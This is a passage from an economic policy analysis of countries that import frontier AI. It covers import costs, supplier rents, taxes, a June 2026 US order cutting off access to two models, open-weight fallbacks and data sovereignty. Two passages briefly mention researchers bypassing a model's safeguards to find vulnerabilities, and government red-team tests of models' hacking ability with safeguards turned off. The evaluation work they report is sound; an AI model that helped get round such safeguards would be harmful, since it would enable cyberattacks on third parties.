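Few governments know how much their countries spend on imported AI. Companies often buy AI as part of a larger cloud contract, or through a regional headquarters in another country. Quach and Huang give the example of a Singaporean firm that pays Amazon's local cloud subsidiary in Singapore dollars. The payment is domestic, so it doesn't show up as an import, although the subsidiary may later send part of the money abroad as profits or to pay for services and equipment.

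Quach and Huang roughly estimated how much ASEAN+3 without China, twelve economies including Japan, South Korea and most of Southeast Asia, pays OpenAI. They multiplied OpenAI's annual revenue, about $25 billion at the time, by each country's share of worldwide visits to ChatGPT between January and June 2026. If all of OpenAI's revenue is proportional to visits, the twelve economies pay it $4.1 billion a year, or about 0.7 percent of their imports of digitally delivered services. Counting only consumer subscriptions gives about $2.5 billion.

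| Economy | Estimated yearly spending on OpenAI | Share of digitally delivered service imports |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $635 million to $1,058 million | 0.35% to 0.59% |
| Indonesia | $494 million to $823 million | 1.6% to 2.7% |
| Philippines | $350 million to $583 million | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| South Korea | $335 million to $558 million | 0.38% to 0.63% |
| Singapore | $81 million to $135 million | 0.04% to 0.07% |

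Quach and Huang had to assume that the same proportion of users pay in every country and that they pay the same amount, so their method assigns OpenAI as much revenue for a visit from Manila as for one from Tokyo. This probably makes the figures for poorer countries too high. Singapore's figure may be too low, because a bank that builds ChatGPT into its own software generates few visits to the website.

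For the region as a whole, the estimate's omissions probably matter more. It excludes Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and any AI inside cloud and business software contracts. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, with $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and that about 47 percent of its sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. If the foreign share has held, customers outside the United States now pay for Anthropic's models at a rate of about $23 billion a year. OpenAI has also grown, and applying the same method to its current revenue would give up to $6.6 billion for the twelve economies.

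The estimated bill for buying AI is about 0.025 percent of GDP for Japan and a little over 0.1 percent for the Philippines. Even if it were several times larger, it would be small compared with either country's total income.

Some of these countries also earn money from AI without training frontier models. In the first quarter of 2026, two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supplied 79 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand export electronics for data centres. A ban only on development would not affect any of this income.

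The Philippines may lose more from its outsourcing customers' use of AI than it spends on importing AI. Its outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million people, and the industry's association has cut its 2028 revenue target from $59 billion to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion. Quach and Huang treat the cut as a sign of AI's effects, though other causes may have contributed. The cut is at least 14 times the upper estimate of what Filipinos pay OpenAI, and a ban on training models in the Philippines would neither cause nor prevent it.

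### Falling prices and future rents

So far, competition has benefited buyers. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Markets* (André et al., 2025) builds an index of quality-adjusted prices, which tracks the cost of a given level of performance, and finds that prices fell by about 80 percent over two years. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* updates the index and finds a fall of nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the same period, the number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 to 47. A model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months.

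Like other cheaper imports, cheaper foreign AI raises a country's real income even if its GDP doesn't change.

But the bill can rise even when the price per token falls. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price per token falls by 80 percent and a task takes 20 times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much. A firm may be willing to pay that if the agent does more valuable work, so a rising bill hurts an importer only when the benefits don't rise with it.

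It is hard to predict whether AI suppliers will keep as little of the value they create as Nordhaus's innovators did. Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy, and NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge much for it, with drugs, where strong patents may let companies keep a large part of the value. AI resembles weather forecasting in that methods spread fast and rivals give away open-weight models. But training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies can try. Outside the Chinese market, four American companies received 96 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models through programming interfaces in 2025, according to Quach and Huang.

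Current profits give little sign of monopoly. Anthropic made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, and Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company is still far from making a profit.

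Importers could still end up paying large rents. Anthropic's loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company blames the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than long-term capacity. When its long-term contracts replace those purchases, its profits could rise without a price increase. By its own adjusted measure, which excludes both the donation charges and pay in shares, Anthropic already has a margin of 15 percent.

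AI companies may also have to accept large losses to keep up with their rivals. If weaker companies run out of money, the survivors will face less competition and can charge more. Investors expect bigger profits. To earn 5 percent a year on a value of $1.4 trillion, Anthropic would need about $70 billion in annual profit, roughly seven times its current adjusted rate. Investors can be wrong. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in technology shares in the late 1990s made sense only if companies could keep about 90 percent of the value of their innovations, and considered about 7 percent more realistic.

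Some of the rents may already be going to companies other than the AI developers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023. An importer's payments could therefore include a large rent even if the AI developer earned nothing. A domestic developer would not have captured the rent that goes to Nvidia, because it would have had to pay Nvidia too.

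### A trillion-dollar economy

If AI adds 0.5 percent a year to income in a $1 trillion economy, annual income after ten years is about $51 billion higher than it would have been. The 0.5 percent is near the middle of the range that Filippucci and colleagues estimate for different countries. Their equation leaves out the cost of supplying the AI, so a country that imports AI has to subtract what it pays for it from this gain.

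If the country pays $5 billion a year for AI services, it keeps about $46 billion, or 90 percent of the gain. If it pays $20 billion for the same benefit, it keeps $31 billion, or 61 percent. Both payments are large by present standards. Even $5 billion would be about 0.5 percent of the country's income, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is currently about 0.1 percent of world output.

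A country that uses AI badly would spend a larger share of its gain on imports. At 0.1 percent a year, near the bottom of the OECD range, the gain after ten years is only $10 billion, and a $5 billion import bill would equal half of that. Such a country would probably buy less AI, but it could easily spend a lot on subscriptions that change little about how its firms work.

Suppose the country would have had a successful developer of its own without a ban, with $30 billion in annual sales at home and abroad. The following numbers are invented, and fairly generous. Profit above a normal return is 20 percent of sales, or $6 billion. The government takes a quarter of that, $1.5 billion, in tax. Residents own half of the company, so they receive half of the remaining $4.5 billion, or $2.25 billion. The company also has 5,000 employees who earn $200,000 a year more than they would elsewhere, which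 adds $1 billion. If a ban prevents all this, the country loses $4.75 billion a year.

| After ten years, per year | $5 billion bill | $20 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from using AI | $51.1 billion | $51.1 billion |
| Gain after paying for AI, with a ban | $46.1 billion | $31.1 billion |
| The same without a ban, with the developer's income added | $50.9 billion | $35.9 billion |
| Share of the net gain lost through the ban | 9% | 13% |

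The bill for AI is the same whether the country imports it or makes it, because a domestic model also has to be paid for. When a domestic developer replaces imports, the country saves their price but uses chips, power and labour instead. The difference between the import price and the cost of those inputs is already included in the developer's profit and its employees' extra pay.

Few countries could count on having such a company. If the chance of getting one were 10 percent, the expected loss would be about $475 million a year, or 1 to 1.5 percent of the net gain. If the developer instead lost money, at least in its early years, as OpenAI did in the third quarter, the ban would spare its domestic shareholders those losses.

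For most importers, the price of foreign AI matters much more than the lost chance to make it. Open-weight models limit that price. If one running on local computers would give the country 80 percent of the benefit, the frontier model is worth only about $10 billion a year more. Customers who can switch would pay at most that much on top of what the open model costs to run. A bill of $20 billion would be plausible only if open models were expensive to run or much worse, or if firms depended so heavily on one supplier that they couldn't easily leave.

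### Getting some of the income back

A government might try to tax the foreign suppliers through a digital services tax, which is a levy on large technology companies' revenue from customers in a country, regardless of where the companies report their profits. Britain has charged 2 percent since 2020 on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. A similar tax on AI services would have an advantage over ordinary corporate tax because even loss-making suppliers would have to pay it. At 3 percent, it would raise $150 million a year if the country spent $5 billion a year on imported AI services, and $600 million if it spent $20 billion.

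Suppliers can pass the tax on to their customers. After Britain introduced its tax, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent, and Google added a 2 percent charge to advertisements shown in Britain. If an AI company does the same, local firms pay the tax and the country recovers nothing from abroad. Suppliers with thin margins have little choice but to raise prices. A supplier with a large rent may absorb part of the tax to keep its customers, so the tax works best when suppliers have substantial market power.

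The tax could also discourage AI use. If each percentage point of adoption adds 0.15 percent to output, the figure used earlier, a 0.1-point fall in adoption would cost a $1 trillion economy about $150 million a year, as much as the tax would raise from the smaller bill. This somewhat exaggerates the damage, because firms that give up AI over a 3 percent price rise presumably gain less from it than most. The tax might provoke retaliation too. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

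Joint purchasing looks safer because it lowers the cost of AI instead of raising it. Hospitals, schools and ministries, perhaps from several countries, could negotiate as one customer. AI companies have high fixed costs, so a large discounted contract can still be worthwhile for them if it more than covers the cost of computing. Anthropic's contract discounts show that big customers get better terms. If public bodies accounted for a fifth of a $5 billion bill, a 10 percent discount would save $100 million a year. That saving is modest and wouldn't directly help private firms.

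The main danger is that everyone ends up with the same supplier and can't leave when the discount expires. Quach and Huang recommend that public contracts include rights to move data, a realistic way out, and technical standards that work with any model. A buyer who can credibly threaten to leave is also more likely to get the discount.

Competition policy could save much more than the 3 percent tax would raise, because it affects the whole bill. In the example, the $15 billion difference between a $5 billion bill and a $20 billion bill is 100 times what the tax would raise from the smaller one. The OECD recommends that authorities make systems work together, watch for partnerships and takeovers that lock in users, and cooperate across borders. It also warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may leave a few companies entrenched.

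A small importer can enforce some of this alone. For example, it can stop a cloud company from forcing customers to take its AI model to get other services, or require suppliers to let business customers take their data elsewhere. But it depends on American and European authorities to break up an American developer or create a rival to Nvidia, and their decisions will reflect their own interests.

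Residents of an importing country can also own shares in foreign AI and chip companies, for example through a pension fund. These shares won't recover the expected rents, because their price already includes them. But if the companies turn out to be more profitable than investors expect, the gains would offset part of the higher AI bill.

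## What happens if foreign access is cut off?

The calculations so far hold only if foreign companies keep selling their models. A country that gains $51 billion a year from AI and pays $5 billion for it has a good bargain, but its firms will have organised their work around a service that somebody else can stop, as the US government did with one such service in June 2026.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

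On 9 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software.

Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. All its other models stayed available.

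The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company later tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

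Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations: the government's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and a claim that the company had shared Mythos with a South Korean telecoms firm without White House permission. Foreign customers could not tell which explanation mattered, because the government had published no criteria for restricting a model.

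Existing law also gave them little warning. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that companies had long relied on official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In these, the Commerce Department held that using software remotely on a cloud computer is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The department now treated remote use of a model as an export. One of its two legal grounds was a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, yet the order also applied to Canadians and Danes.

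Access came back in stages. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Who | What they lost | When they got it back |
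|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers everywhere | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| American organisations in Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 | From 26 June, if the government approved them |
| Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion with the government when the controls ended |
| The European Union | Access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered in early June | Unclear at the start of July |

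The damage was probably small for most customers, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and they could return to whichever Claude model they had used the week before, or try a competitor's. But Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses which had already built the models into their operations stopped in the middle of tasks. Buying through a big cloud company did not help, because the order bound Anthropic itself. Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June, according to SC Media UK.

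The episode is good evidence that a government can cut off a model overnight. But we can't infer much from it about how much harm a serious cut-off would do, because customers lost only the newest model, for less than three weeks, and everything else kept running.

It may also have been short because Americans lost the models too. If AI companies learn to check nationality, a future administration could cut off foreigners alone and would face much less pressure at home to relent. The exemptions of 26 June were already a step in that direction.

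### Waiting lists and Chinese controls

Foreign customers can also face delays in getting a model. Anthropic gave its first partners an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Information Age reports that Australia's security agencies and infrastructure operators got it only in early June, when the company extended Project Glasswing to 15 more countries. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, puts the Australian wait at two months.

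OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were also restricted at first. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government asked the company to begin with vetted partners only. OpenAI gave the government the partners' names and called the restriction a short-term step towards wider release. Such delays could become routine. Compliance Week reports that, under an executive order of 2 June, officials are designing a voluntary scheme that would give federal agencies up to 30 days with a new model before its release.

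A short delay does little harm to an ordinary business. If a six-month delay lowers a country's income by about 0.25 percent, as calculated earlier, a two-month delay would lower it by about 0.08 percent. Australia's wait was different because Mythos Preview is a tool for finding security holes, so the harm from a two-month delay depends on whether attackers find the same holes first.

China also has export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it could restrict its companies' future models. Countries that treat Chinese open-weight releases as insurance against American pressure would then be vulnerable too. Beijing might impose such restrictions if, for example, somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

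The American order stopped hosted access. If that happened again, an importer would want downloadable Chinese models. Chinese restrictions on new weights would cut off future versions of those models, though copies the importer had already downloaded would keep working.

### Four ways to lose a model

Governments cause the most alarming losses, but companies can also take a model away or make it less useful.

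| Cause | What the customer faces | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government forbids the supply | Sudden loss that the supplier cannot lawfully prevent | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June |
| The company withdraws or withholds the model | Loss of access, or a place in a queue | Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos Preview |
| The company changes the price | The same service at a higher cost | Some subscriptions included the returned Fable 5 only until 7 July, after which customers needed usage credits |
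| The company retires or alters a version | A substitute that may behave differently | Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which blocks more harmless coding requests and passes them to an older model |

A company may withdraw from a country because it dislikes the local rules or has run out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers financially fragile because they depend on investors' continued confidence, but expect that a competitor would buy a failing laboratory rather than let its service disappear.

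A supplier retiring a model version is usually the mildest problem, since the replacement is normally better. But a bank that has spent months testing one model for checking loan applications has to test the new one too, and it can keep using the old one in the meantime only if the supplier agrees.

For many other imports, a country can prepare for all four by stockpiling. Oil importers store enough to last for months. Users of older software had similar protection, because a program on their own computer kept working after the maker stopped supporting it. Quach and Huang explain that hosted AI can't be stockpiled, because the supplier performs the computation when the customer asks for it. Prepaid credits only give the customer a right to request future answers, and in June 2026 no quantity of them would have produced an answer from Fable 5.

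### Suppliers, contracts and treaties

Using several suppliers protects well against trouble at one company. An individual can switch chatbots in minutes, but a firm takes longer because it has to adapt its software, repeat its security checks and sign another contract. It can do most of this in advance.

Contracts with several suppliers offer limited protection because most of the leading ones are subject to the same government. An importer with both Anthropic and OpenAI contracts in June would have lost access to Fable 5 and then been left out of the first group to get GPT-5.6. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as well. In practice, a second country means China, which brings other risks. France's Mistral is the main European alternative, but it trails the American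 laboratories.

Businesses have been slow to pay for this kind of insurance. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) cites research by CUDO Compute, a cloud company with a commercial interest in the findings. In that research, 46 percent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 percent still put cost and performance first. Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody took the possibility of an American cut-off seriously before June.

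Contracts can protect customers from the supplier's own decisions. A large customer can negotiate a year's notice before the supplier retires a version, or a limit on price increases. But no contract can require an American company to disobey its government. So Legion's lawsuit challenged the directive, arguing that it exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

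A promise would therefore have to come from the government. Woodward and Rogoyski want importing countries to seek standing guarantees like those for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if the supplier country breaks them. Britain is reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries, and leaders discussed a scheme for trusted partners around the G7 summit in June. National AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, want at least some warning. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to the relevant American information.

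Lists of favored countries can be short-lived. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a framework that gave 18 close allies preferential treatment in AI exports, and the Trump administration rescinded it four months later without replacing it.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and has since kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because American assurances were never fully credible.

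A treaty would still be useful because it would make a cut-off slower and more embarrassing for the country imposing it. It might also give hospitals and security agencies an exemption that they would otherwise have to request. But a treaty may require concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, secured American support for a huge AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

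### Leverage from the chip industry

Some importers supply goods they could withhold in return. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC earns about 73 percent of the world's revenue from making chips for other companies. Japanese firms supply nearly all the equipment that coats and develops silicon wafers for ASML's machines, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments use such strengths when negotiating access.

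The events of June 2026 don't suggest that this leverage prevents a cut-off, since South Korea's strength in memory chips made no visible difference. *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reports that the country's agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing when the directive hit them.

Stopping exports would take effect more slowly than an AI cutoff. Anthropic switched its models off within hours, whereas a chip factory could keep using the lithography machines it already has. An export ban would also hurt the country's own most valuable companies and risk its supply of the American-designed chips it needs to run models at home. Threatening to stop exports is therefore more useful in slow negotiations over a long-term agreement than in an emergency.

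Most importers, including Norway and the Philippines, have no comparable leverage. Even those that do are in a weaker position than the United States. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, told Axios in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* that no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to give the administration second thoughts.

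AI companies are unlikely to withdraw voluntarily from a large market because foreign customers provide a growing part of their revenue. That commercial interest did not stop the Commerce Department from intervening.

### Open weights on domestic computers

A country that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using AI even if every foreign supplier withdraws. CEPA, an American policy institute, sees this as one of the attractions of open models, since no country can suddenly ban their use. That is true of a copy that the user has already downloaded and has the hardware to run.

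Such a fallback is somewhat out of date. Quach and Huang measure its lag with an index of AI capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. They take the score of the best open-weight model and count the months since a closed model first reached it. In data to June 2026, the lag was about four to six months. The best closed models' scores have been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so the best open-weight models were about 5 to 7.5 points behind. The gap has varied, but open-weight models have never caught up.

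The next month brought a much stronger open model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

- On 41 tasks that involved exploiting recent vulnerabilities in a piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so on about 20.
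- In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.
- Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times in ten.

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get that performance. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on an average lag. An open model that is five months behind overall may be adequate for summarising contracts but much too weak for a security agency that needs to find vulnerabilities before an enemy does.

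The hardware is harder to obtain than the weights. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes of chip memory at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill more than eight of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips working together.

Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, a 64-chip installation costs about $2 million to $3 million, and $100 million would buy 30 to 50 of them. Those installations could keep ministries, hospitals and power companies supplied with a good model, but they would not replace the AI that a whole economy uses every day.

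Private firms could rent chips for the rest, though Quach and Huang note that this would change the form of the dependence, not end it. A firm that owns a copy of the weights can move it between cloud companies. But if most of those companies are American, an order covering cloud computing as well as AI models would defeat the arrangement. Demand would also jump on the day of a cut-off, when everyone tried to rent the same chips.

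New releases might also stop, if the Chinese government restricts them or the developers decide they can no longer afford to give their best work away. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Within days, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a joint defence of open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that organisations should keep the weights on their own computers, because a government can close a download site as easily as a programming interface.

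A stored model keeps working but doesn't improve. If open releases stopped today and closed models kept improving at their present pace, in two years a stored open model would be about two and a half years behind them.

### What an outage might cost

Suppose AI adds 3 percent to a country's output, and the country loses that entire gain for 18 days, the time between the June directive and its removal. The loss is 0.03 × 18/365, or about 0.15 percent of a year's output. In a $1 trillion economy, that is about $1.5 billion. If a fallback preserves four fifths of the gain, the loss is about 0.03 percent, or $300 million.

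| Length of the outage | Loss without a fallback | Loss if a fallback keeps four fifths of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 0.15% of a year's output | 0.03% |
| Six months | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| One year | 3% | 0.6% |

Applied to the first row, these figures are far above anything that happened in June, when customers lost only one product. They are also too high for work that can wait, because a consultant whose AI tools fail for a fortnight may write the same report in July.

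But 0.15 percent is a ceiling only if firms can go back to working as they did before. A call centre that has replaced half its staff with AI can't. If it loses access to the model, it can answer only half as many calls, which leaves it worse off than if it had never used AI. As a country adopts more AI, more firms will be in that position, so the daily loss is likely to grow faster than the benefit.

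The calculation also averages over services that differ in importance. A few hours without a model that schedules ambulances could do more harm than weeks without one that writes advertisements. Security is a particular worry because attackers can keep using AI after defenders lose access, either by running open-weight models or by misusing closed ones through ordinary accounts.

A supplier country can also benefit from the ability to cause an outage without using it. It can ask for support on trade or on policy towards China while mentioning access to the next model. A table of lost output would not include any concessions it won this way.

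Fear of a cut-off could also be expensive. On the earlier figures, each percentage point of adoption is worth about 0.15 percent of annual output. If worry about American reliability kept one firm in a hundred from building AI into its work, the country would lose as much every year as it would in a complete 18-day outage. The confidence that a tested fallback gives those firms may be worth more than the protection it provides during outages.

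### What a development ban adds

Norway has no frontier developer and no ban on developing frontier AI, and it was as exposed to a cutoff in June 2026 as it would have been with a ban. A ban makes a country more exposed only if the country could otherwise have trained a replacement for the foreign models. The cost figures that Woodward and Rogoyski collect suggest that few countries could have done so.

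| What a country might buy | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic computers to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A version of an open-weight model fine-tuned for the national language | Less than $10 million per model |
| Independent testing, and training for the people who run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
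| One frontier model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

A development-only ban leaves everything in the first and third rows legal, and everything in the second if it exempts ordinary fine-tuning. Woodward and Rogoyski think small and middle-sized countries should buy these same things. The rest has to be bought repeatedly, and the computing cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

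Even very well-funded programmes have not produced independence. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and still relies on American chips. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, while a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has some 550,000. Britain's main public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180. Woodward and Rogoyski find no country outside the United States and China credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. The United States Studies Centre reaches the same conclusion about Australia and advises it to negotiate for access instead.

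If foreign access were cut off, a country would need only a good enough model rather than a frontier one, and models at a given level of performance get cheaper to train. The computation required to reach that level halves about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than $10 million in 2026.

A country that had spent $100 million on 3,000 chips for its fallback could train the 70-billion-weight model from the first section in about two months, if the chips ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, which is typical for training. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the Biden administration's framework would have controlled a closed model's weights, would take the same chips more than two and a half years, and the resulting model would be badly out of date by then.

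The smaller, two-month run needs 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so a ban with a limit of 10^25 would allow it, but MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 would not. Under any fixed limit, the models that a country may train improve as methods improve. This reduces the added exposure to a foreign cutoff that the ban creates, but it also weakens the ban.

For most countries, the option to develop frontier AI domestically is worth little because so much would have to go wrong before they used it. Access to foreign hosted models would have to end for years rather than weeks, and open-weight releases would have to stop or fall far behind. The country would also need to keep its supply of chips, most of which are American designs. A government that had cut off the models would probably cut off the chips too, leaving the country with only those it had already installed.

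France and its neighbours would lose more. Mistral is behind American companies, but the US government can't order it to stop serving French hospitals. A ban would end Mistral's frontier work, and with it one of the few alternatives that is neither American nor Chinese. Europe as a whole also has the best chance of any importer of funding a serious programme, as it did with Galileo, so it would lose the most bargaining power by promising never to start one.

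The legislature could provide for the ban to lapse if a cut-off lasted more than, say, six months. That would restore the legal right to train a replacement, but the people who knew how might have left years before. Engineers who run, test and fine-tune foreign models would keep some of the relevant skills, but they would lack the experience of managing a large training run, which the leading laboratories have gained over many attempts and mostly keep to themselves.

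## Who controls the data sent to a foreign model?

Even if a foreign service is never interrupted, a country that relies on it risks losing some of its data sovereignty, meaning its legal and practical control over data about its people, firms and government. Customers have to send the service the material they want it to work on, which for a hospital can include a patient's medical history.

### One patient's notes

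Suppose a doctor in Lyon asks an American company's model to summarise a patient's notes. The hospital's computer encrypts the notes and sends them to a data centre, which may be in France, Ireland or Virginia. There the provider's computer decrypts them, runs the model and sends back an encrypted summary. The provider may still hold copies of the notes and the summary afterwards.

The hospital's contract settles most of what can happen to that copy:

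- The provider may store it for some weeks to look for misuse, unless the hospital has negotiated immediate deletion.
- The provider's staff may read it if an automatic filter flags it.
- The provider may train later models on it. Consumer services often do this unless the user objects, while business contracts usually forbid it.

But no contract can stop a court or an intelligence agency from ordering the provider to hand the copy over.

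Using a data centre in France would keep the notes in the country, but American courts could still give the provider orders, and only the provider could change how the model behaves. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localisation, which only requires that data be stored in the country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it.

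A French company could instead run a Chinese open-weight model on computers rented from a German firm in Frankfurt. The notes would leave France, but no American or Chinese company would handle them. The Chinese developer's training would still influence the summary.

### Why encryption doesn't hide the request

Ordinary encryption protects the notes from anyone who intercepts them or steals the disk they are stored on, but not from the computer that runs the model. A language model converts each piece of text into numbers that reflect its meaning and calculates with those. Well-encrypted notes look like random characters, so the model couldn't summarise them unless they were decrypted first.

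Some calculations work on disguised data. A hospital could add a secret random number to each patient's age, have an outsider add up the disguised ages, and then subtract the sum of the random numbers from the total. Cryptographers can extend this idea to any calculation, but it adds an enormous amount of computation, and a large model already needs a great deal to produce its answers.

Confidential computing is more practical. The notes stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip, which is designed to keep out even the company that owns the machine. The hospital then has to trust the chip's designer and verify which software is running.

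### American orders and European limits

In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they keep it. But under European data protection law, a foreign court's order for personal data is generally enforceable only if an international agreement supports it, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other.

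In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French permission. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not. heise online's *Not sovereign* adds that the question concerned data from UGAP, which buys services for schools, town halls and other public bodies. Carniaux was admitting that a transfer was legally possible, but not that one had happened.

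The companies gave more detail to an inquiry in the lower house in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified that investigators using the CLOUD Act to get the content of files need a judge's approval and probable cause to expect evidence of a specific serious crime. She noted that a 2023 EU regulation gives European authorities a similar power to demand evidence from providers, wherever they store it. She also said Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said it had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

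Intelligence requests are harder for outsiders to check. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies obtain foreigners' communications from providers without a warrant for each person. Google Cloud's representative told the inquiry that American law prevents the company from discussing these requests, and that it can publish only broad numerical ranges, such as 0 to 500. AWS said its own statement covered secret requests as well. The risk is probably remote for most patients, but a defence ministry or an aircraft manufacturer has more reason to worry.

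European law also restricts sending the notes to the United States. The simplest legal basis for doing so is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 decision in which the European Commission accepted that participating American companies protect personal data adequately. The EU's highest court annulled two earlier arrangements because of American surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies for Europeans.

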